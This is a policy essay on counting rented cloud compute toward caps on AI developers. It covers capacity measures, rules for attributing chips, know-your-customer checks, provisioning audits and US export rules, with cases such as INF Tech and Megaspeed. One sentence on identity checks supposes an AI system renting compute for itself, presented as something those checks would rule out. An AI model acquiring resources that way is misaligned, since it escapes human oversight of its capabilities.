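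A developer that rents 120,000 chips for a month uses as much compute as one that rents 10,000 for a year, but a cap meant to slow a software-driven intelligence explosion should treat them differently. The first developer could run twelve times as many automated researchers at once. It probably wouldn't make a year's progress in a month, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, but it would move much faster. An annual limit on cumulative compute would permit both rentals or neither, while a capacity limit of 50,000 H100e would permit only the 10,000-chip rental. However, a patient developer can accumulate any amount of compute under a capacity limit, so it doesn't replace a limit on training runs.

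### Peak, average and contracted capacity

The number of chips a company owns changes slowly, but its rented capacity can double overnight and drop back the next morning, so the law has to specify when to measure it.

*Peak capacity* is the most capacity a customer had at any moment in the reporting period. It shows short bursts but not how long they lasted. A developer that normally rents 40,000 chips and adds 20,000 for one weekend has the same peak as one that rents 60,000 all year. Under a peak limit, companies would have to leave part of their allowance unused as a margin. The measure also fails if the regulator checks only on fixed dates, because a developer could switch off its on-demand machines the night before. Hourly billing records would solve that problem.

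*Average capacity* is the number of chip-hours in a period divided by the number of hours. It allows for an occasional busy weekend, but averaging over a long period can hide a large burst. A developer that rents 120,000 chips for one month and none for the other eleven averages 10,000 over the year, the same as the slow developer's steady rental. Averaging over a month would reveal that burst but understate a shorter one, since 360,000 chips for ten days also average 120,000 over a 30-day month. If automated research could produce large advances within months, as some fear, the averaging period should be a week at most.

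*Contracted capacity* is what a customer's agreements entitle it to use. It gives a regulator early warning because agreements are signed before the chips arrive. But it leaves out on-demand and interruptible chips, which no agreement guarantees, and includes chips that may never run. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, signed a $150 million contract to rent a cluster of Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia, with operations due to start as early as 2027. In November 2026 it abandoned the deal after the United States moved to restrict such rentals, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. Contracted capacity would have included the whole cluster from signing until cancellation, although none of the chips had run. The cluster's peak and average capacity would have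 stayed at zero.

Moonshot was serious about renting the capacity. It reportedly agreed to pay about 50 percent upfront, when 15 percent is typical. On a $150 million contract, that is $75 million instead of $22.5 million. A regulator that learned of this cluster only after it was running would have missed the best time to stop it.

The best basis for a cap is probably the highest capacity available to the customer in any hour. This means all delivered reserved chips, busy or not, plus any on-demand and interruptible chips that are running. A developer with 30,000 reserved chips, 8,000 on demand and 5,000 interruptible would count as having 43,000, even if 18,000 of the reserved chips were idle. Contracts for later delivery would be reported but not counted in the total. If a contract requires the provider to keep chips free so that the customer can expand at short notice, those chips are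 in effect already reserved and should count.

### Counting toward the provider, the customer or both

Counting rented chips toward the provider is the easiest rule to enforce, because the provider has purchase records and a physical site, and a regulator wouldn't need to know anything about its customers. Outsiders currently know very little about those customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates from Epoch AI's data that US cloud providers have around 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022, but the share rented by Chinese companies is unknown. If providers track that figure, they don't publish it or, as far as the article's author knows, share it with the US government.

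But this rule would limit the wrong companies. Like the title test, it would leave developers that rent their chips with totals near zero. A provider with 1.2 million chips and thousands of small customers would exceed a cap of 1 million, even though none of those customers could train a frontier model.

Counting rented capacity toward the customer's total puts the limit on the company that decides what the chips compute. Finding out who that company is requires identity checks on customers, and the regulator would also have to verify how much each one rents. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, list "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor examines how much capacity a cloud provider supplies to its customers. They rate the method as medium in effectiveness, fairly invasive, and new to export control. It would suit a cap well, because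 the provider's installed chips should equal its customers' rentals plus its own use plus idle machines. If a provider has 100,000 chips and its records account for 90,000, the auditor knows that 10,000 are unaccounted for.

The advantage of counting rented chips toward both the provider and the customer is that they still appear in the provider's total if the customer uses a false name. But suppose a provider has 900,000 chips and rents 300,000 to each of three developers. The four companies' totals would add up to 1.8 million, twice the real number. Under a cap of 500,000 chips per company, the provider would be in violation even though no developer uses more than 300,000. The doubled total would also be misleading if a government used it to set a national limit. A regulator can keep most of the advantage by requiring both companies to report the rental but counting it only toward the customer.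 It could then investigate any mismatch between the two reports.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX rent out chips and also develop AI, so they can move chips between the two businesses. Consider a company of this kind with 1 million chips. Its own AI lab uses 300,000, customers have reserved 400,000, another 150,000 are running on demand, 100,000 are running as interruptible capacity, and 50,000 are idle. Its total depends heavily on the rule:

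| Attribution rule | Provider's total | Customers' combined total | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider only | 1,000,000 | 0 | Customers have no limit |
| Customer only | 300,000 | 650,000 | Idle chips are in nobody's total |
| Customer, with idle chips counted toward the provider | 350,000 | 650,000 | Each chip counts once |
| Customer, with idle and interruptible chips counted toward the provider | 450,000 | 650,000 | Interruptible chips count twice |
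| Both | 1,000,000 | 650,000 | All rented chips count twice |

When a provider has its own AI lab, it makes sense to count interruptible chips toward both the customer's total and the provider's. The customer decides what the chips compute now, but the provider could give them to its own researchers within minutes. By using these chips and its idle ones, the company in this example could expand its lab by half in an afternoon. If only current use counted, its total would leave out this extra capacity until the lab was using it. Reserved chips are much less of a concern during the contract, but the provider gets them back when it ends and could arrange for many contracts to end in the same month. It should have to tell the regulator in advance how much capacity it expects to get back.

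A provider could also rent chips to an outside company that does research for the provider's lab. Those chips would nominally count toward the customer's total. The rule should count them toward the company the work is for, though a regulator might need to read research contracts to identify that company.

### When the customer is also a provider

Cloud companies rent from each other, as Microsoft does from CoreWeave. If "customer" means the company that signed the provider's contract, a developer could avoid the cap by having a friendly reseller sign instead.

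To prevent this, each company in the chain would have to report the capacity it passes on, and the chips would count toward the last company identified in the records. Suppose a provider rents 100,000 chips to a reseller, and the reseller can show that 60,000 go to one developer and 30,000 to another. The remaining 10,000 would count toward the reseller until it identified their users. This would give resellers a reason to keep good records, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to hide something. If the law instead counted rented chips toward every company in the chain, a chip that passed from a provider through two resellers to a developer would count four times.

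The trade in physical chips shows why a rule that doesn't require proof of intent is useful. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia's chips pass from a few large distributors to a scattered network of small resellers. Under US export law, Nvidia and the companies that build its servers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips, although they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip's paper trail isn't feasible. Rented capacity leaves fewer traces than chips do, since nothing goes through customs.

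A developer can also split its purchases. If it needs 100,000 chips and rents 10,000 through each of ten resellers, every reseller sees only a mid-sized customer. To catch this, one regulator would have to receive all the reports, match the names and add up the amounts. The US rule of November 2026 also covers access through intermediaries, since it "looks through the direct customer" (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). But its threshold applies to one data center or a group of linked ones, so ten unconnected sites might each stay below it.

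### What happened when the law counted only purchases

From October 2022 the United States restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China, but not rentals of them. TechSpot explains that a data center operator in a permitted country could buy the chips and resell access to them as a cloud service, including to Chinese companies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, could have limited this through export license conditions but had not done so. BIS had few ways to limit rentals from data centers inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Carnegie suggests that the gap may have been deliberate, because renting let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept business with American providers, and left Washington the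 option of restricting rentals later.

The best-documented case is INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal reported it in November 2025 in *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules to Access Nvidia's Top Chips* (headline listed in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup*, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes the transactions. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 server racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Indosat installed the chips in Jakarta and rented them to INF Tech.

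Tom's Hardware reported that the chips stayed in Jakarta, which made the deal possible, though PC Gamer wrote that they "made their way to China". No restricted company bought, received or owned a chip, and lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said all foreign customers face the same regulation, whether they come from China or the United States.

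According to the Journal's sources, Indosat bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed up to use them, so the demand came from Shanghai even though an Indonesian company made the purchase. Representatives of Fudan University, whose AI institute INF Tech's founder heads, reportedly took part in the negotiations, although only INF Tech signed. If the university's researchers also used the machines, a count based on who signed the contract would leave them out. The cluster was small by the standards of OpenAI or xAI, but it was three times the size at which the US rule of November 2026 would require a license. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives that threshold as about 750 H100s, and Blackwell chips are faster.

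In *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, Huang and Lin (2025) describe a fund that also signed up customers, in China, Singapore and Indonesia, before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia. They also reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take them home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the matter, according to Fortune (2025).

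These rentals may add up to a large share of China's compute. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites data from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, suggesting that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If so, China's total capacity would be a third larger than a count of the chips inside the country would show at the end of 2026, and half larger a year later. These projections predate the new rule, and Moonshot's cancellation suggests that the rule may slow the growth.

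The allegations about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, involve far more chips and are much less certain. The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies sidestep the export restrictions. Its sources were more than half a dozen current and former officials and other people familiar with the companies, all anonymous. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* draws two different allegations from that report: that Megaspeed made the chips available to Chinese companies, or that it re-exported them to China. Before November 2026, renting out the chips from Southeast Asia would probably have been legal, as it was for Indosat, but shipping them to China without a license would not have been.

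C4ADS (2026), a US research group, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed rented much of this equipment to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a license to sell to them. One of the six is reportedly an Alibaba unit, and Alibaba called its listing "erroneous". According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the department cited the risk that the companies would divert technology, so the listing doesn't establish that they did. The Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation but had not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

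Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centers, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could chips in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. A cap that counted only chips in use would leave the missing ones out of everyone's total. If the cap instead assigned untraced chips to the last company known to have them, they would count toward Megaspeed's total until it showed where they were. Inspectors would also have to test the machines they counted. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers.

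## Identifying cloud customers

Suppose a cloud provider's records show that a company called Northlake rented 9,000 chips last month. The regulator can't use that figure to enforce a compute cap until it knows who Northlake is. It could be an independent business, or a name that a developer at its limit uses to rent more chips. A rule that counts rented chips toward the customer therefore needs a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the provider establishes who a customer is, and who is behind it, before granting access.

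Banks developed these checks to prevent money laundering. In the United States, the checks are based on the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress strengthened in 2001 (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). A bank must verify each customer's identity, find the people who own or control a corporate customer, investigate risky customers more closely, and keep monitoring the account. It reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury.

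From 1972 to 1985 regulators didn't enforce the law's reporting requirements, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people split large sums across several days or accounts, a practice called "structuring" that is now a crime. A compute cap with a reporting threshold would tempt cloud customers to split their usage in the same way.

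### What a provider would collect

Egan and Heim adapt the banking requirements to companies that rent out large amounts of compute. The provider would first establish the customer's *legal identity* by checking its name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and an official number such as a tax identifier against government registries. This would also confirm that the account belongs to a legal entity and not to an AI system buying compute for itself.

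The provider would also record the names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity documents of the customer's *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control it. Egan and Heim expect most companies to have this information because their banks already ask for it. Customers that want to hide their owners are harder to check. For these, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers borrow banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer.

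The provider would also look at the *source of payment*. In Egan and Heim's scheme, unclear funding is a warning sign, and a customer that can't explain it could lose access. Under a cap, the source of payment would help show whose compute it is. If a developer pays Northlake's bill, or lends it the money, Northlake is probably using the chips for the developer.

Finally, the provider would record the *capacity ordered*, its intended use, and whether the customer will sublet any of it. Customers usually negotiate orders for thousands of chips with the sales team, so the provider knows the size before delivery. For customers who buy gradually instead, Egan and Heim suggest alerts at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.

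Existing KYC tools would need some changes to enforce a cap. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that chip exporters screen high-risk buyers against five US government lists, including the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists, using software that searches corporate records for hidden links. A front company for OpenAI or Anthropic would pass this screening, because neither is on any list of sanctioned companies. The regulator would have to give cloud providers a list of the capped developers so that the software could search for links to them. The software would still miss any link not in its data, which Avellar and Grunewald regard as the method's main vulnerability.

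### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and interviews, including six with commercial providers, to work out what providers know about their customers. The table combines their findings with what a cap on holdings would need.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? | Would a holdings cap need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet address | Yes | Much of it | Yes, to find whose total the chips belong in |
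| Type of chips, number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Almost impossible | Yes, to find how much to add |
| A cluster's power use and network traffic | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by slowing the work down | Only to check an exemption |
| Activity of individual chips | Some do | Partly, by slowing the work down | Only to check an exemption |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Does not apply | No |

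A provider can make a good guess at what a large customer is doing. Training a big model tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with distinctive patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the internet. Researchers used records of more than 3,000 jobs to train software to recognize such patterns, and it identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten model designs was running. Heim and colleagues warn that the researchers ran most of those jobs themselves under tidy conditions. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

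Providers can't normally read a customer's code or data. Some sell "confidential computing", which uses security features in the chips to make that technically impossible. This complicates enforcing a law that limits training runs, which requires knowing how much of a customer's compute went into one model. Heim and colleagues treat the total a customer rented as only an upper bound on the size of any one run. A holdings cap avoids this problem because it limits the total.

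A cap depends on one fact that billing records don't contain, which is whose research the chips are doing. A contractor's experiments look the same as the developer's own. Providers meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so they might notice Northlake's machines exchanging large files with a developer's cluster every night. That would justify an inquiry but prove nothing, since companies have many reasons to exchange data.

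### US rules and proposals since 2021

The first step toward KYC for cloud services was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, rather than mainly at AI. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing machines) to verify the identity of foreign account holders (Justia, 2024). The order relied on emergency economic powers. Export law offered no obvious alternative, because BIS, the export-control agency, had advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

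Egan and Heim published their scheme in October 2023, before Commerce had proposed a rule. They wanted closer checks on far fewer customers, covering only those using about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wherever they were based. Providers would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, and the government could order them to cut a customer off. Egan and Heim consider this more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can suspend a rental at any time but nobody can recall a chip after export. Under a cap, a regulator could likewise stop a developer from exceeding its limit by telling the provider not to deliver the next order, whereas it would have to find and switch off chips that the developer owns.

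At the end of that month, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to require reports from providers whose foreign customers trained very large models. In January 2024 the department proposed one rule to carry out both orders. It had three parts, according to National Law Review:

- US providers and their foreign resellers would run a customer identification program.
- Commerce could restrict access for particular foreign persons or countries.
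- Providers and resellers would report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

The identification program had to be written and risk-based. The public could comment on the proposal until April 29, 2024 (*BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, 2024). Providers couldn't escape the reporting duty by avoiding the facts, because willful blindness counted as knowledge (Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*).

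The proposal would have been a poor basis for a cap because it covered only foreign customers, which left out American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Executive Order 14110, domestic developers reported their own training runs, and cloud providers did not have to confirm the reports. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the customer checks to domestic developers of frontier models, partly so that the government could compare developers' reports with providers' records.

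The proposal probably had no legal force at the end of 2026. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rested on Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could have finalized them, but Avellar and Grunewald, writing in mid-2026, still discuss checks by cloud providers as a future possibility. Instead, the government attached know-your-customer conditions to particular chip exports. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) lists sales to some Middle Eastern countries and sales of certain chips to China as examples. The government went further in its remote access rule of November 2026, under which it expects chip suppliers to keep records of the checks foreign data centers run on their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*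 (2026).

Some other governments collect information about data centers' machines but not their customers. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. A European Union directive requires sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for roughly 500 H100s, to report their energy performance. Either kind of record could help a regulator find providers that haven't registered. Of the eight plans for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include KYC for compute providers: the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path*.

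### Renting below the reporting threshold

A reporting threshold leaves a gap when a developer splits its rentals among providers. Suppose the law caps developers at 500,000 H100e and makes providers report any customer that rents 10,000 or more. A developer already at its cap rents 9,000 from each of 20 providers. It now has another 180,000 chips, and no provider has to report any of them. If $k$ is the number of providers and $r$ is the reporting threshold, the capacity $H$ that a developer can hide in this way is limited by

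$$H < k \times r$$

Keeping hidden capacity below 5 percent of the cap (25,000 chips) would require a threshold of 1,250 chips with 20 providers and 625 with 40.

A provider can deal with some structuring alone. Egan and Heim expect providers to detect one customer posing as several, because they probably already do this to enforce their terms of service. They also expect few customers near the threshold, since most use either far less compute than a frontier developer or about as much. That describes a market in which customers gain nothing by staying under the threshold. After the Bank of Boston penalty, bank customers had a reason to stay under their reporting threshold, and many did.

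The other protection is that developers prefer a single large cluster, as Egan and Heim point out, because chips that train one model together must exchange data quickly. Twenty clusters of 9,000 chips connected by ordinary internet links are a poor substitute for one cluster of 180,000. But the small experiments and model copies behind automated AI research can run on separate clusters with little loss, so a threshold that catches nearly all large training runs could still miss much of that compute.

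Heim and colleagues worry about a different maneuver, in which a developer trains part of a model with one provider and then continues with another, so that neither records the full amount of computation. This wouldn't help a developer evade a cap on the compute it holds, because the developer has only one provider's chips at a time.

### How a provisioning audit works

The compute provisioning audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose have four steps:

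1. The provider gathers the logs that show which machines each customer had, along with billing records and any measurements of utilization or power use.
2. It calculates each customer's cumulative compute. If it didn't measure utilization, it assumes a default value or estimates one from power use.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the result with the chip-hours on the customer's bills.
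4. It reports the totals, with the supporting records, to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

The comparison in the third step is the main safeguard against incomplete logs. If a provider billed Northlake for 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, Northlake had 10,000 chips on average. If the logs show jobs for only 5 million chip-hours, the other 2.2 million could be idle time on reserved chips or jobs missing from the logs. An auditor enforcing a limit on training would have to find out which, but under a cap that counts idle reserved chips, the auditor can use the billed figure either way.

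Avellar and Grunewald designed these audits for a possible export rule limiting how much computation foreign cloud companies could sell to certain customers. Under a holdings cap, the audits would have to measure capacity instead, which auditors could read hour by hour from the same logs. Reports would also have to be more frequent, because if a developer doubled its capacity in January, a twice-yearly report might not reach the regulator until July. Providers could send their billing figures automatically each week. The audits could stay infrequent, since they would check that providers were reporting the weekly figures honestly.

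A dishonest provider could leave a customer out of its reports. Avellar and Grunewald describe a partial remedy for chip exports, a government platform that compares exporters' KYC reports with shipment records and flags large buyers that have no report. Under a cap, such a platform could compare the chips each provider bought with the capacity it reported. Egan and Heim also suggest rewarding employees who report violations, as in banking.

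### Adding up the reports

An audit of one provider can't detect a customer that has split its rentals among twenty. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge this and call for an information-sharing platform among cloud companies, modeled on a US program through which banks exchange signs of fraud. But fraud tends to leave something suspicious in at least one bank's records, whereas a rental of 9,000 chips looks normal to the provider. A cap therefore needs a registry that collects every provider's rental figures and adds them up, whether or not anyone is suspicious.

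The registry would have to match customers across providers. If each provider uses its own account numbers, Northlake Ltd. and Northlake Research Inc. could be one customer or two. The registry could use tax numbers within a country and, across borders, the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators already use for companies. A developer can create many companies, each with its own valid code, so the registry would also need the beneficial owners' details or the name of the ultimate parent.

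Providers would have to report chip use for the same hours. Suppose a developer rents 30,000 chips from one provider on Monday, gives them up, and rents 30,000 from another on Thursday. If each provider reported only its weekly peak, the registry's total would be 60,000, although the developer never had more than 30,000 at once. Hourly figures would prevent this, but they would also reveal a good deal about a developer's plans, such as when it starts a large training run.

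Limiting hidden capacity requires a low reporting threshold, but full background checks on every customer with 1,000 chips would be slow and expensive. Two thresholds would solve this. Above about 1,000 H100e, a provider would verify the customer's legal identity and report its capacity. The provider would have to investigate owners and funding in depth only above a much higher threshold, or when the registry's total for a customer approached the cap. Egan and Heim suggest a similar combination, with light checks for all cloud customers and detailed ones for frontier developers.

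Providers that shared customer lists might break US antitrust law, because they compete for the same customers. Egan and Heim hope for an exemption like the one implied in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies learn which customers they have in common without revealing the rest. It would identify Northlake as a shared customer, but in its basic form it wouldn't add up Northlake's chips. A government registry avoids the antitrust problem because each provider reports to the regulator and sees nobody else's figures. Before delivering a large order, a provider could ask the registry whether the order would put the customer over the cap, and get back only a yes or no.

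Data protection law is a limited obstacle. Heim and colleagues note that rules such as Europe's GDPR protect people and place fewer limits on data about companies. Capacity figures are company data, but beneficial owners' names, birth dates and home addresses are personal data. Providers could keep the personal data in their own files and send the registry only company identifiers and chip counts, unless an investigation required more.

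Finally, the registry's operators need to know who the providers are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner. If some of those chips belong to small cloud companies that haven't registered, a developer could rent them without appearing in any report.

### The providers' objections

Providers can point to the cost of KYC in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They answer that a compute scheme would affect only a small number of customers at a few large, well-funded providers, and that one of those providers, Microsoft, had called for such checks. This answer depends on a threshold at the scale of GPT-4, and a cap would need a much lower one. Even so, 1,250 H100s cost about $39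 million at 2025 prices, so a provider that rents that many to one customer can afford to check the customer's registration documents. The capacity figures come from bills the provider prepares anyway.

Privacy is the more serious objection. Customers trust cloud companies with trade secrets, and *Compute Monitoring*, a law journal article, warns that governments could make providers disclose more than usage and transaction data to find out what the compute is for. A holdings cap requires less of this disclosure than a limit on training does, but exemptions would create pressure for more. If the law exempted advertising systems or scientific simulations, regulators would want evidence from customers who claimed the exemption. A regulator trying to show that Northlake worked for somebody else would also want to read its contracts and perhaps its files. How much privacy customers lose therefore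 depends largely on how many exemptions the law allows and whether inspectors need a court order to go beyond billing records.

Providers also warn that customers would move abroad. Heim and colleagues report that critics, including a US presidential advisory committee, considered identity checks on all foreign customers ineffective against hackers and harmful to American providers. Egan and Heim accept that a purely American scheme could push privacy-conscious customers toward countries with looser rules. They propose first aligning the rules with Europe and Japan and, if that fails, threatening to withhold American chips from countries or companies that don't adopt the rules.

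A developer that moved its rentals abroad would still be subject to its own country's cap, but the regulator would lose the provider's report and have to rely on the developer's own account of how much it rented. The law could require capped developers to rent only from providers that report to the registry. The regulator could enforce this duty against the developer, and foreign providers would have a commercial reason to register. The duty would not stop a developer from renting abroad through a front company, because the regulator can't enforce it without knowing who is behind the company.

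## US rules that limit compute by company

Export controls are the closest existing US rules to a limit on how much compute one company can have. BIS, the agency that runs them, decides which foreign buyers may receive advanced chips, so it has had to define which chips belong to which company. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited how many chips buyers could receive and where large operators could install them, but the government never enforced it. Its remote access rule, published on November 19, 2026, requires a license when a foreign data center supplies more than a set amount of compute to Chinese and certain other companies.

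### The AI Diffusion Rule

The BIS rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world, with exceptions. Most countries outside a group of close US allies got a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. All the buyers in a country shared the allocation, so one company could have taken most of it.

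The exception for small orders did limit each company, which could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or just under 1,700 H100s. The limit applied to the "ultimate consignee", the company that takes final delivery, and covered yearly deliveries, not total stock. A company that bought the maximum every year for five years would have had about 8,500 H100s. Rented chips counted toward the limit of the cloud company that received them, so a developer could have used 17,000 H100s after one year by renting from ten cloud companies that had each bought the maximum.

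With the universal authorization, a large American or allied cloud company could build data centers in many countries without a license for each shipment. In return, it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the allied group and put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. BIS's regulations, as republished by the website CustomsMobile, base these shares on the total TPP of the advanced chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities".

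This definition combines a title test with a common ownership test. Because of the title test, a company's total included chips it rented to others but not chips it rented from them. The definition covers parents and subsidiaries but doesn't mention sister companies, which would count only if BIS treated everything the parent owned as part of the parent.

The location limits were percentages, so they didn't restrict a company's total compute. A company with 900,000 H100e in allied countries could have had another 300,000 elsewhere, and that second number would have grown as it added chips in allied countries. A cap could use BIS's method of adding up a corporate group's chips, but it would need to compare the sum with a fixed number.

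According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the remote access rule formally removed it. Companies never had to calculate their totals under it, so there is no evidence of how they would have tried to reduce them. BIS still uses a quantity limit for some sales to China, though that limit too applies to a country rather than a company. Under conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026, shipments of a licensed chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.

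### The 12 million TPP trigger

The remote access rule added section 744.24 to the export regulations. It protects against *restricted companies*, meaning companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12 million aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so

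$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}840} \approx 757.6$$

A data center can therefore supply up to 757 H100s without triggering the requirement. At 2025 prices, 757 H100s cost about $24 million.

The trigger measures capacity, so renting 800 H100s for a day exceeds it just as renting them for a year does. It also covers access that a data center has agreed to provide later, so a deal like Moonshot's in Indonesia could need a license before any chips arrived. A rental that exceeds the trigger can still be legal, because BIS reviews each license application individually and could approve a cluster of any size.

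Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes the rule as targeting "overseas data centers that remotely supply significant volumes of compute to companies headquartered in" the restricted countries. The plural "companies" suggests that the 12 million TPP threshold applies to the total for all restricted customers at a site. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also uses the plural when describing the threshold. Katten writes of access for "a" restricted company, which would give each customer its own threshold. Suppose ten Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s in one Malaysian data center. The operator needs a license only if the threshold applies to their combined compute.

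### Linked data centers

To stop operators from avoiding the trigger by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, the rule adds up the access that restricted companies have across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so the buildings don't have to be close together. If an operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese developer at each of two linked sites, the total is 1,000 and the operator needs a license.

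It isn't clear how closely two sites must work together to count as linked. Morrison Foerster joins the three functions with "and", while Katten joins them with "or". If all three are required, an operator could let customers move workloads between two sites but keep their data separate, and argue that the sites weren't linked. If any one is enough, sharing workloads would link them. Large cloud companies routinely do all three within a region, so the difference matters most for smaller operators with a few sites.

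Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. That would make compliance easier, but an operator might also be able to get around the rule by running each site as an independent business, with its own network and storage, and supplying 757 H100s to restricted customers at every one.

### Subsidiaries, resellers and models made for others

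The ultimate-parent test is based on the company at the top of a customer's chain of ownership. If a company in Beijing owns a company in Singapore, which owns a company in Brazil, the Brazilian company is restricted wherever it rents its chips. This is stricter than checking the customer's address, and a supplier must know who owns the customer to apply it.

The rule also covers access provided through intermediaries "to or for" a restricted company. Suppose a data center rents 2,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which sublets 900 of them to a developer in Shanghai. The data center has no contract with the developer, but it still exceeds the trigger. The rule covers models made for restricted companies too, so it would apply to a European contractor that used 900 H100s to train one for the Shanghai developer. Coverage therefore depends on who benefits from the compute as well as who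 logs in to the machines. Of the existing rules on compute, this one comes closest to the principle that chips should count toward the company the work is for.

Data centers will often lack the information they need to apply this test. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know much more about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. A reseller has reason not to reveal its customers, since the data center could then sell to them directly.

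### Who has to check, and what happens if nobody answers

The chip supplier must show that it didn't know about a prohibited use by obtaining records of the data center's checks on its customers, including any "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries. Jones Day points out that "knowledge" under export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

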